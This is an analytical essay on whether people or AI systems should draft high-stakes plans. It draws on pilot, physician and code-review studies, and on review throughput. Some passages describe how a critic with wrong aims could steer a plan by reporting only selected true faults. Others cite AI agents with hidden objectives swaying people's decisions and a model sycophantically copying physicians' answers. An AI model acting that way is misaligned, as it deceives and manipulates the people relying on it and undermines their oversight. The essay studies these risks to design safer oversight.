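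An AI critic becomes a proposer when it gives the content of a step before that content appears in the person's draft. If it writes "two convoys need the bridge at six," it reports a fault and leaves the officer to find a remedy, but if it writes "send the second convoy by the quarry road," it supplies part of the plan. The officer can still refuse the quarry road, but is then reviewing an AI proposal, so that step belongs to the AI-proposes arrangement even if the officer wrote the other nine.

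People who wrote the original draft aren't very reliable at rejecting flawed revisions to it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran an experiment with 129 students on a data science course. The students had 20 minutes to write a small research plan for a data analysis, and then received eight suggested revisions from the language model GPT-4.1. The researchers deliberately made four of them flawed. One introduced an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source.

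Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Students who also had to write down their reasons adopted 86% of the sound suggestions, which widened the gap from 16 points to 45, but they still adopted 41% of the flawed ones, and many of their reasons were superficial. An experienced officer with lives at stake would probably refuse more bad advice than a student in a class exercise. But if an AI system with wrong aims had written the suggestions, a low rate of dangerous human drafts would have offered little protection.

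A critic can also steer a plan without suggesting any content, because every plan has weaknesses and the critic can choose which to report. If it reports the real problems with the north road in an evacuation plan but omits those with the south road, the officer will tend to move the convoys south, even though every statement in the critique would pass a fact-check. To do this well, the critic needs a target plan, and a strong differential critic has one because it contains a strong planner. A hospital that installs such a critic still lets that planner influence its ambulances, though only through critiques.

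### Understanding the plan

A person who writes a plan knows why each step is there. If a flood destroys a bridge during a hospital evacuation, the officer who wrote the plan remembers that intensive care went first because the receiving hospital changes shifts at six, and can work out what else has to change. An officer who only approved the plan has to reconstruct that reasoning or ask the AI system, which may be unreachable or may have caused the problem.

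It seems to matter whether people form their own ideas before they see an AI's. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) used 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions to study people writing about whether social media is good for society while an AI assistant, set to favour one side, suggested text at the cursor. Writers spent much of the effort that normally goes into forming ideas on reading and judging suggestions, which often arrived before they had finished thinking. Topics that the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the essays, even after accounting for text that writers had accepted directly. The findings suggest that a person who drafts alongside an AI system does less of the thinking than one who drafts alone, though these were short opinion pieces and the effect on a plan may be smaller.

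However, people can understand a plan without writing it. An officer could study an AI-written plan, rehearse it and answer questions about it before signing, possibly in less time than drafting would take. Writing a plan doesn't guarantee understanding it either. In a large hospital, a dozen people may each write part of the plan, and perhaps none of them understands all of it. The case for human drafting would be stronger if drafting also helped people notice faults, which researchers have tested separately.

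### A record from before the advice

People are bad at noticing how AI systems influence their own work. The writers Bhat and colleagues studied didn't notice the assistant's influence and felt in full control because they could in principle edit anything. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people who used AI for a first draft were almost always dissatisfied with its text. What they wrote stayed anchored to that text anyway, though they insisted that they had kept control and authorship.

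People can feel more ownership of their work even as the machine's share of it grows. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers with an AI assistant took roughly 28–30% of their final drafts from it and made fewer edits than when they worked alone. When the assistant matched a writer's style, adoption of its text rose by about five percentage points, and writers also felt more ownership.

A hospital can't reliably learn what its officer originally wanted by asking the officer afterwards, but it can compare the final plan with a saved draft to see every step that changed after the AI system's advice. Researchers detect manipulation in a similar way. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI agents, some of which had hidden objectives. Shifts in the participants'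 ratings of their options after the conversation were part of the evidence that the agents with hidden objectives swayed people. Agents given only a hidden objective could be as effective as agents equipped with established psychological tactics.

The danger of manipulation probably varies by field. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), models explicitly told to manipulate had a clear effect on what people did with money in a finance test, but no clear effect in a health test.

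Keeping a record is a good reason to write something before consulting an AI system, but the officer need not write a complete plan. In half an hour, the officer could write a page stating which patients are too frail to move, which roads to distrust and what risks to accept for the staff. A full draft would add some information, since people often discover how they would trade one wish against another only when they try to plan. It would also preserve guesses and shortcuts that the officer would gladly drop. The record can show that the officer was influenced but not whether the influence was harmful, because a change from the first draft may mean that the officer learned something from the critique.

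### Responsibility

If a patient dies in the fourth convoy, an inquiry can ask the officer who wrote the plan why the convoy took that road. An officer who approved an AI-written plan may honestly answer that it looked reasonable. Irandoust described this decision burden.

Clear responsibility improves safety only indirectly. People may take more care over a plan they will have to defend, and an inquiry that can establish why something went wrong may prevent it from happening again. But a rule that whoever signs the plan answers for it can make responsibility just as clear without human drafting. Human authorship mainly adds fairness, because the person who answers for a decision also made it.

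Human drafting clarifies responsibility only if the draft remains the person's own. If most of the final content came from the AI critic's corrections, the company that built the critic may escape scrutiny because the plan carries a human's name. A log of who supplied each step would be a more accurate basis for assigning responsibility than the name at the top of the plan. Such a log would work equally well when the AI proposes the plan, so responsibility is a weak reason to insist on human drafting.

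### When the human draft is itself the danger

People write careless and occasionally malicious plans without any help from AI. The bound on picking among drafts accounts for these plans, because ε includes every dangerous human draft, whatever the cause. However, the bound only limits how far a bad critic can multiply the human failure rate. If one draft in 50 is dangerous, a malicious critic with eight drafts to pick from can raise the risk to about 15%. A good critic would bring the risk well below one in 50 by rejecting dangerous drafts, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the critic is good.

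Having humans propose plans does not by itself protect against a malicious author, and a critic that willingly points out the weaknesses in a harmful plan makes matters worse. Requiring a second person to sign off on the plan would help more.

The better reply to this objection is that a careless officer endangers one hospital, while a flaw in an AI planner used by a thousand hospitals can reach all of them, perhaps on the day a storm floods a whole region. Officers' mistakes vary more, unless they all trained on the same faulty manual. This reply is weaker if the hospitals also share one critic that writes free text, because the critic's bias would push all their plans in the same direction.

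A harder objection is that a worse plan can kill people even when everyone's aims are good. Human crews in DASH-3 produced valid plans only about half the time on problems outside their training. MIRI describes a related weakness in quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Evacuations meet that condition because an ordinary choice of road can determine who survives.

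A rough calculation helps to weigh the two dangers. Suppose that ordinary mistakes ruin 5% of human-drafted plans, even after an AI critique, and 2% of AI-drafted ones, and that each such failure costs C. Suppose also that an AI planner's wrong aims cause a disaster with probability *p*, at a cost of K, and that human drafting would prevent it entirely. Human drafting is safer only if

p × K > (0.05 − 0.02) × C

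If the chance *p* that an AI planner has wrong aims is 1 in 10,000, human drafting is worthwhile only if the disaster it prevents is more than 300 times as bad as an ordinary failure. If an ordinary failure kills one person, the disaster must kill more than 300. In a hospital with 300 patients, human drafting could therefore do little better than break even. These numbers are invented, and for someone who thinks that AI planners have wrong aims one time in 100, the disaster would need to be only more than 3 times as bad. But the calculation favors human drafting by assuming that it prevents all such disasters, when a critic that writes free text could still cause some of them.

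Human authorship is most likely to add safety in work where the worst plan would do vastly more harm than an ordinary mistake, such as commanding weapons or running a national power grid, and where human planners rarely produce dangerous drafts. The planners must also finish their drafts before any AI system advises them. Then either the number of messages the AI critic could send, M, counted over all rounds, must be small enough that M times the average risk is still acceptable, or the reader must be able to check the critic's advice and willing to reject whatever fails the check. Neither condition holds when an evacuation officer has an hour to deal with a page of fluent corrections.

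## Do people catch more errors when they draft the plan first?

An evacuation officer who has already planned the convoys should notice when an AI system's plan sends them over a weak bridge. Drafting makes the officer study the roads and provides a plan to compare with the AI's. But the officer may defend a poor draft, or abandon a good one because the AI's plan looks more polished. Some early support for drafting first came from blood bank experiments in which a program criticised technologists' own answers. The two most informative experiments, which tested airline pilots in the 1990s and physicians in the winter of 2024–25, support different answers.

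### Thirty pilots and three tools

Airliners often have to change route in the air because a storm has moved or an airport has closed. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave this task to 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots used a program that showed routes and weather on a map, and each route's fuel, arrival time and turbulence.

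The program came in three versions, and ten pilots used each. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and timing. In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. In the automatic version, the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened, and the pilot could still use the other two tools.

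The sketching version resembles the arrangement in which the human proposes, except that its pilots never saw a route from the computer, even after drawing their own. The experiment therefore compares planning without a machine's plan to planning with one. It can't show whether pilots who had drawn a good route would have kept it after seeing a different one from the computer.

Every pilot solved the same four cases. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

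| Flight | Choice | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route, close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A slower route to the south | 4 | 1 at most | 0 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | The shorter route, north of a storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

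Layton and colleagues picked the third case because the computer handled it badly. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, and some were too tall to fly over. The program treated the weather forecast as certain. Under its default limits of no rain and no turbulence, it found a gap between two severe storms and sent the aircraft through. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly and close such a gap. A western route was safer, though bumpy in places, and the program suggested it when pilots relaxed the limits to allow light rain and turbulence.

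Four pilots in the automatic group took the poor route, compared with three in the constraints group and one in the sketching group. These numbers are small enough that the differences could be due to chance. If the version made no difference, and five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have taken that route either way, random assignment would split them at least as unevenly as four to one about 30% of the time. The stronger evidence is what the pilots looked at and what they said while thinking aloud as they worked.

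### Why drawing a route helped

The effect of drawing was clearest in the first case, where a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all 30 pilots went north of it. A pilot who was drawing the route eventually reached a navigation point where he had to choose between continuing east and starting to turn south towards the destination. To choose, he zoomed in on that part of the map and could see that the southward leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. Pilots who saw this began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten in the sketching group chose a wider route.

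In the other two groups, 18 of the 20 pilots looked at the computer's finished route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it. They had the same weather data as the pilots who drew routes and could have zoomed in on the same leg, but they could approve the whole route without doing so.

All the routes chosen in the first case were reasonable, so the extra caution didn't prevent a mistake there. But an officer planning an evacuation would face similar choices. Someone who drafts the convoys' route has to decide what to do at the river, and so looks at the bridge, while someone who approves a finished route might check only that it reaches the right hospital.

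The researchers missed the same weak spot. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they didn't foresee that this would matter in the first case. They write that they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group.

Blind trust in the computer doesn't explain the bad choices in the third case. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. Several produced the better western route but rejected it solely because they saw moderate turbulence near its end. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without considering how the storms beside it might grow. One pilot said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

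The pilots treated the computer's suggestion as the default. They looked for a reason to reject each alternative, and once they found one, they kept the suggestion without looking for reasons to reject it too. Telling reviewers to consider alternatives would not have solved this problem, because these pilots had already considered them.

### What drawing a route cost

In the second case, a pilot could go north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of those ten never opened the wind display.

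Seven of the ten pilots in the constraints group didn't open it either, but nine of the ten went north because the computer suggested a northern route. So a good planner can protect people from their own oversights, and people who draft alone lose that protection.

The third case was harder to plan by hand. One pilot in the sketching group went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route. Two others each tried six routes before settling on one.

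The one pilot in the sketching group who took the poor eastern route also found it by drawing leg by leg. At each point he compared only the next few legs, and he turned east early on to stay farther from a nearby storm. These choices led him between the two severe storms, and he never compared his whole route with a western one. He, too, said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Drawing leg by leg had exposed a weak spot in the first case, but this pilot missed one despite being fully involved in the planning. Layton and colleagues accordingly reject the simple rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved.

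The fourth case had no clearly right answer. A single storm near Dallas was drifting northeast. The northern route was shorter, while the southern one used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer but stayed farther from the storm's path. A third of the pilots thought the extra safety was worth it. Only two pilots in the automatic group went south, compared with four in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. If it is real, the suggestion changed how much risk the pilots accepted, even though neither route was a mistake. A hospital faces a similar choice when it decides how much danger to accept for a frail patient in order to move everyone sooner.

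### Dispatchers and soldiers

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground, and described it in a similarly titled report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that an early suggestion from the computer can affect how people understand the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence people towards a poor decision.

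The repeat with dispatchers makes it less likely that the effect was specific to pilots. But the dispatchers used the same program in an identical experiment, so the result doesn't show that the effect extends to other planners or other flaws.

A military study with a different program found no benefit from drafting first. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder asked 18 members of the US armed forces to list what an enemy force might do in each of three scenarios. Their program, Weasel, generates every arrangement of enemy units that fits a set of assumptions. In one scenario, its list left out the arrangements in which the enemy guards every line of approach.

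Each participant used three procedures, one per scenario. In two of them, participants wrote their own list before seeing Weasel's, then either chose between the two lists or revised their own. In the third, they saw Weasel's list first.

Five people repeated Weasel's omission, and four of them had written their own lists first. Two of the three procedures had people draft first, so three or four of the five would probably have drafted first even if the order made no difference. The numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of people who made the mistake with Weasel as three.

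Only one person left out these arrangements when working by hand. If five is the right count, at least three people wrote a list that included them, then abandoned it after seeing Weasel's. Similarly, in the student experiment by Tao and colleagues, people who had written their own research plans still accepted many flawed revisions.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a risky route. Average quality did not fall when people used Weasel in the flawed scenario, and across all three scenarios it rose, mainly among the less experienced participants. An omission may also be harder to notice. A pilot can see on the map that a route runs between two storms, but nothing in Weasel's list showed that arrangements were missing. Participants had to notice that their own list included an arrangement the program's list lacked, and then trust their own list.

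Knowing that a tool makes mistakes may not be enough either, because users still have to work out which answers are wrong. *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* reports that people learned how far to trust a route-planning aid but still performed worse, possibly because they anchored on its incorrect result.

### Seventy physicians

The pilots who drew their own routes never saw the computer's routes. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the question by giving every participant the AI system's answer and varying when they saw it. The participants were 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Of these, only the next steps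 form a plan, and it is a short one.

The AI system was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave it the case at the start and used its analysis to form their answers. In the physician-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. For this group, the system both proposed its own analysis and critiqued theirs, comparing the two and commenting on each diagnosis. The physicians then revised or kept their answers.

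Two graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them. Physicians scored 75% unaided, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The 75% comes from the original answers of the group that answered first, so the rise to 82% is a change in the same physicians' scores after they saw the analysis.

The paper gives two scores for the AI system alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The 87% appears to be the mean and the 90% a rounded median, since the discussion gives the median as 89.5%. The 87% is therefore the figure to compare with the physicians' averages, but it comes from only 30 AI answers, and chance could explain its difference from either group's result.

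The three-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of physicians going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the AI-first group. But the result makes a large overall advantage for physicians answering first unlikely, at least on cases like these.

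The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. Still, these decisions matter most to a patient, and answering first did not improve them.

Anchoring could explain this result, because a pull towards the AI's answer helps people when that answer is better than their own. The AI averaged 12 points above the unaided physicians. The physician-first group closed 7 of those points, and the AI-first group closed 10. If the AI had instead scored 12 points below the physicians, and they had moved towards its answers just as far, the physician-first group would have fallen to 68% and the AI-first group to 65%, so answering first would have been better. Real physicians would probably resist some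 of the bad advice, but the example shows why the better order depends on who is more often right.

Even in this trial, some physicians who answered first switched to worse answers after consulting the AI system. The group's scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Everett and colleagues could count these losses only because the physicians had recorded an answer before seeing any advice. The AI-first group recorded no such answer, so its equivalent losses can't be counted.

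All six participants who broke the protocol were in the physician-first group. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers, and others didn't start a new conversation for each case. The analysis included their results, as is standard, because removing them could bias the comparison. Six of 43 is about 14%, and this was in a supervised session with a facilitator available to help. More people would probably skip steps in a busy hospital. The physician-first group averaged 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, but the difference could be due to chance. Without the six, the physician-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

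The way people and AI exchange their answers may matter more than who answers first. An earlier trial with the same cases and scoring found that physicians with access to an ordinary chatbot did not improve significantly, although that chatbot alone scored about as well as the one in the later trial. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their own trial to the structured comparison. But their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

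The cases were written summaries, so the physicians didn't have to examine a patient or decide what to ask. The model they used is also now far behind the best available. Seeing a better model's answer first would be more useful on average, though its mistakes might be harder to spot.

### When the AI system copies the person

Anchoring also affected the AI system. The system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in its input. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases, half from each group, to see whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of a physician's original diagnoses. It did in 48% of the physician-first cases. In the AI-first cases, where the system had seen no answers, they compared its analysis with the diagnoses a physician in the other group had given for the same case,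 and it contained all three only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

These percentages represent 14 cases against one for diagnoses, and 15 against seven for next steps. Everett and colleagues ran the check only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and they used another AI model to judge whether two phrases meant the same thing. But a gap of 14 to one is hard to explain by chance. The researchers link the pattern to sycophancy, which training can encourage by rewarding answers that people like.

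An AI critic that copies the draft is less likely to find its errors, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the draft is right. Suppose an officer picks the right road 75% of the time. An independent critic objects to 80% of the wrong choices and, by mistake, to 10% of the right ones. When that critic raises no objection, the road is right about 93% of the time. Suppose instead that the critic endorses the officer's choice in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. It then catches only 40% of the wrong choices, and when it raises no objection, the road is right only about 83% of the time.

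The officer can't tell the two critics apart when they agree with the draft. In the trial, 97% of the physician-first group said seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence probably came from seeing their own answers repeated.

Withholding the draft until the AI system has finished its own analysis would prevent this. The software would have to enforce that order, since a written instruction to ignore the draft did not work. The participants who broke the protocol by pasting in only the case accidentally kept the AI's analysis independent of their answers. But this remedy turns the system into a differential critic, which keeps its analysis independent but has the drawback of showing the officer a rival plan.

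### Errors a person can see

Drafting first helps most when the machine makes an error that the person can recognise but might not think to look for. The pilots knew that storms grow and that forecasts fail. Drawing a route led some of them to apply that knowledge at the right place on the map, while seeing a finished route gave them less reason to do so.

People can catch some errors without drafting anything. One physician in the AI-first group noticed, just by reading the case, that the system had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. People would miss other errors whether or not they drafted first. An officer who doesn't know that a bridge has a weight limit will send ambulances across it in a draft and approve the same crossing in an AI-written plan.

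The pilots' results allow a rough estimate of when drafting is worth its cost. In the third case, where the computer's route was poor, 40% of the automatic group took it and 10% of the sketching group did, a difference of 30 percentage points. In the second case, where the computer's route was good, 40% of the sketching group chose a slower one and nobody in the automatic group did. Let *f* be the share of cases in which the machine's plan is poor in a way that people can recognise. Let R be how many times worse it is to follow such a plan than to follow a somewhat inefficient human one. Drafting does less harm overall if

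0.30 × f × R > 0.40 × (1 − f)

If the machine's plan is recognisably poor in one case out of ten, R must be more than 12, and if in one out of 100, more than 132. These thresholds could be far off, because the percentages come from groups of ten and from pilots who never saw a machine's route after drawing their own. But R has to rise as the planner improves, because the drawbacks of drafting apply in more cases and drafting prevents a disaster in fewer.

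R could be very high for an evacuation. Sending ventilator patients onto a road that is about to flood is easily more than 132 times as bad as arriving eight minutes late. When staff are moving a few stable patients between wards on a routine afternoon, the worst recognisable mistake might cause a half-hour delay, and a planner that makes such a mistake in one of every 100 plans should probably write the first draft.

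## How much speed does a required human draft cost?

The estimate from the pilots' routes counted the harm that poor plans do, but not the time people spend writing them. Let *h* be the minutes a person needs to draft a plan, *c* the minutes to read and answer the AI's critique, and *r* the minutes to review a plan that an AI system drafted. Throughput, the number of finished, checked plans per hour of human work, is then

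human proposes: 60 ÷ (h + c)

AI proposes: 60 ÷ r

Crews in DASH-3, the Air Force's battle-planning experiment, typically took about 19 minutes. Let *h* be 19, and suppose *c* is 2. A person then finishes about 2.9 plans an hour. With AI drafts, the rate depends on how long the person spends on each one.

| Minutes reviewing each AI draft | Plans per hour | Compared with human drafting |
|---|---|---|
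| 2 | 30 | 10.5 times as many |
| 5 | 12 | 4.2 times as many |
| 15 | 4 | 1.4 times as many |
| 21 | 2.9 | Equal |

The AI planner is the same in every row, and most of the apparent gain in speed from dropping the human draft comes from shallower review. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, a person who stops drafting but still reviews carefully gains about one plan an hour. Cutting that review to two minutes would add another 26 plans an hour.

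These figures also assume that the reviewer accepts every plan. Suppose three in ten fail, as they did with one tool in DASH-2, and the reviewer writes a replacement for each. The average time per plan is then 15 + 0.3 × 19, or 20.7 minutes, which eliminates the speed advantage. A reviewer who repairs faulty plans instead of rewriting them would keep some of that advantage.

### How long careful review takes

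The broadest measurements come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, the professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster. But if an expert reviews each output and redoes the 61% that don't beat a professional's work, the job gets done only 1.12 times faster. If the expert keeps requesting new attempts until one is good enough, it gets done 1.39 times faster. Using the weaker GPT-4o made the job slower.

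Newer models would fail less often, and an expert can usually fix a weak draft without starting again. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recalculated the result assuming that nothing had to be redone. Even if every GPT-5 output were perfect, the 109 minutes of review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

The closest measurement for plans comes from software. Many coding agents can write a plan for a developer to approve before they change any code. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers review such plans with ordinary tools and with one that helps them question assumptions and add tests. Review and revision, including the agent's revision time, took 8.2 minutes with the ordinary tools and 18.0 with the new one. Closer review thus took nearly as long as the 19 minutes that DASH-3 crews spent drafting, though the tasks were different. Felder and colleagues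 also interviewed ten practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans without careful review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some expected to inspect the code afterwards, which only postpones the review.

A two-minute review can be enough when faults are easy to see. Before radiotherapy, doctors outline the organs they want to protect from radiation. *Economics achieved through the use of artificial intelligence–powered contouring solutions* (Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors in a network of cancer clinics took 18.7 minutes to outline these organs by hand in breast cases and 2.1 minutes to edit an AI system's outlines. The doctors timed themselves, and other clinics may be slower. For pelvic organs, doctors in the network averaged 2.4 minutes of editing, while *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated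 Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* reports that junior doctors still need about ten.

AI drafts save less time when a case needs more care. For *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) timed eight radiologists on 1,054 chest X-rays, first unaided and later with AI-drafted findings. The median time for a normal X-ray fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. For critical X-rays it fell from three minutes to 1.9, but there were only 28 of them, so the true saving could be zero. The study didn't test whether the faster reports were as accurate.

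High stakes also limited the time saved in planning a Mars drive. In December 2025, Claude planned a drive of about 400 metres for NASA's Perseverance rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the route through their usual simulation, reviewed it and made minor changes. They have good reason to check, because an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve their planning time.

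Having the AI draft first sometimes saves no time. In a pilot with three physicians and 24 cases, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found that AI drafts were about as good as the physicians' own reports but saved no time, because the physicians still had to verify everything. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial also took nearly as long per case when they saw the AI's answer first.

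Checking saves the most time over drafting when a person can see a fault without redoing the work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. In interviews, they favoured delegating tasks that were easy to verify. The officer checking an evacuation plan can see in seconds whether every ward has a destination, but may need several phone calls to learn whether a bridge can carry loaded ambulances.

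### How much review is enough

A short review isn't always careless. If a planner rarely errs and its errors are cheap to put right, long reviews waste time. Lijo adapts a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, to work out how long a reviewer should spend. Let *t* be the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault that is present, and *e* the share of drafts with a fault. The review time that minimises total work, including the work that missed faults cause later, is

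t × ln(e ÷ e₀), where e₀ = t ÷ (cost of a missed fault − cost of repairing one found in review)

Both costs are in minutes. If *e* is below e₀, review isn't worth the time.

Suppose finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and one draft in 100 has a fault. If a missed fault adds ten hours of later work, the reviewer should spend less than a minute on each draft. If it adds 1,000 hours, the reviewer should spend about 24 minutes, more than the 21 minutes needed for a human draft with a critique. But with that much work at risk, a colleague should probably check the human draft too, so the whole process of human drafting and review would also take more than 21 minutes.

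In this example, each tenfold fall in the planner's error rate shortens the review by only about 11.5 minutes, until review stops being worthwhile. The reviewer also has to know the error rate. In the ten-hour case, review stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts have a fault, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 352 checked drafts with no faults. A hospital won't have 352 real evacuations to check, but it could use simulated ones.

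Lijo also tested what happens when the reviewer's estimate is wrong, using an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs. When told correctly that 30% of drafts had an error, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer of the nine possible checks, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. False confidence in a planner can therefore look like higher throughput, although people may respond differently from an AI reviewer.

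### The draft as a share of the whole job

Drafting a plan is usually only part of a job. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit on the whole. If drafting takes up a share *s* of the job and nobody can speed it up, making everything else *k* times faster makes the job

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/s. Suppose a 100-hour project includes 20 hours of human drafting, so *s* is 0.2. Even if machines did the other 80 hours' work instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it can go at most 5 times faster. With two hours of drafting, *s* is 0.02 and the limit is 50.

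With a more modest speed-up, where machines do everything except the drafting ten times faster, the project with 20 hours of drafting takes 28 hours and the one with two hours takes 11.8. Either would take 10 hours if the drafting sped up as well, so the human draft adds 18 hours to the first project and 1.8 to the second.

Drafting also becomes a larger share of the job as the rest speeds up. Two hours is 2% of the original project but 17% of the 11.8-hour version. If machines did the rest 100 times faster, those two hours would be about two-thirds of the total. A rule that people must write the plans might barely slow a company today but become its main source of delay in a few years.

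Amdahl's law also applies when AI proposes, because machines can't speed up human review either. In GDPval, review took 27% as long as doing the work. At that rate, 5.4 hours of review would replace 20 hours of drafting, and the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 5 times to about 18.5 times.

Loading and driving take most of the time in the hospital evacuation. If the officer drafts for three hours and moving the patients takes 27, removing the drafting time shortens the evacuation by only a tenth. It saves even less if the ambulances need those three hours to arrive.

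### When reviewers can't keep up

Software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff can review. Code differs from a plan, but reviewing either takes people's time. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this figure overstates the real productivity gain. As the amount of code grew, human review became "a new bottleneck", which the company explains by Amdahl's law. Claude now checks every proposed change as well. Anthropic's staff also generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

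*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. After the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than similar ones to get from first human review to a decision, though much of that may be waiting.

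The company thus kept up partly by having people review less. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, so the reviews people no longer did may have been catching few problems. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

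Time pressure has a similar effect without AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that patent examiners who have less time per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) show mathematically that it can be rational to check less as a queue grows, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others.

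Their model also shows why a small difference in throughput can matter. Suppose one person handles 2.5 requests for plans per hour, arriving at random times. Drafting averages 21 minutes per plan and keeps that person busy 87.5% of the time, while careful reviewing averages 15 minutes and keeps them busy 62.5% of the time. If the time per plan varies widely (with a standard deviation equal to its average), a request waits about 147 minutes when the person drafts and 25 when they review. A reviewer can handle only 1.4 times as many plans per hour as a drafter, but here reviewing cuts the wait by a factor of almost six.

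That benefit depends on the AI's plans being good. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI drafts relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing them, plus the expected work of fixing missed errors, takes less human time than doing the job by hand. At Meta, AI made writing code faster, but reviewers were falling behind. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded by letting software approve many low-risk changes, which removes people from review as well as drafting.

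### Deadlines

Throughput doesn't determine how soon the first plan is ready. Ten officers who can write ten plans in 21 minutes still can't write one in 21 seconds. If a plan is due in less than *h* + *c* minutes, a human draft is impossible however many people are available.

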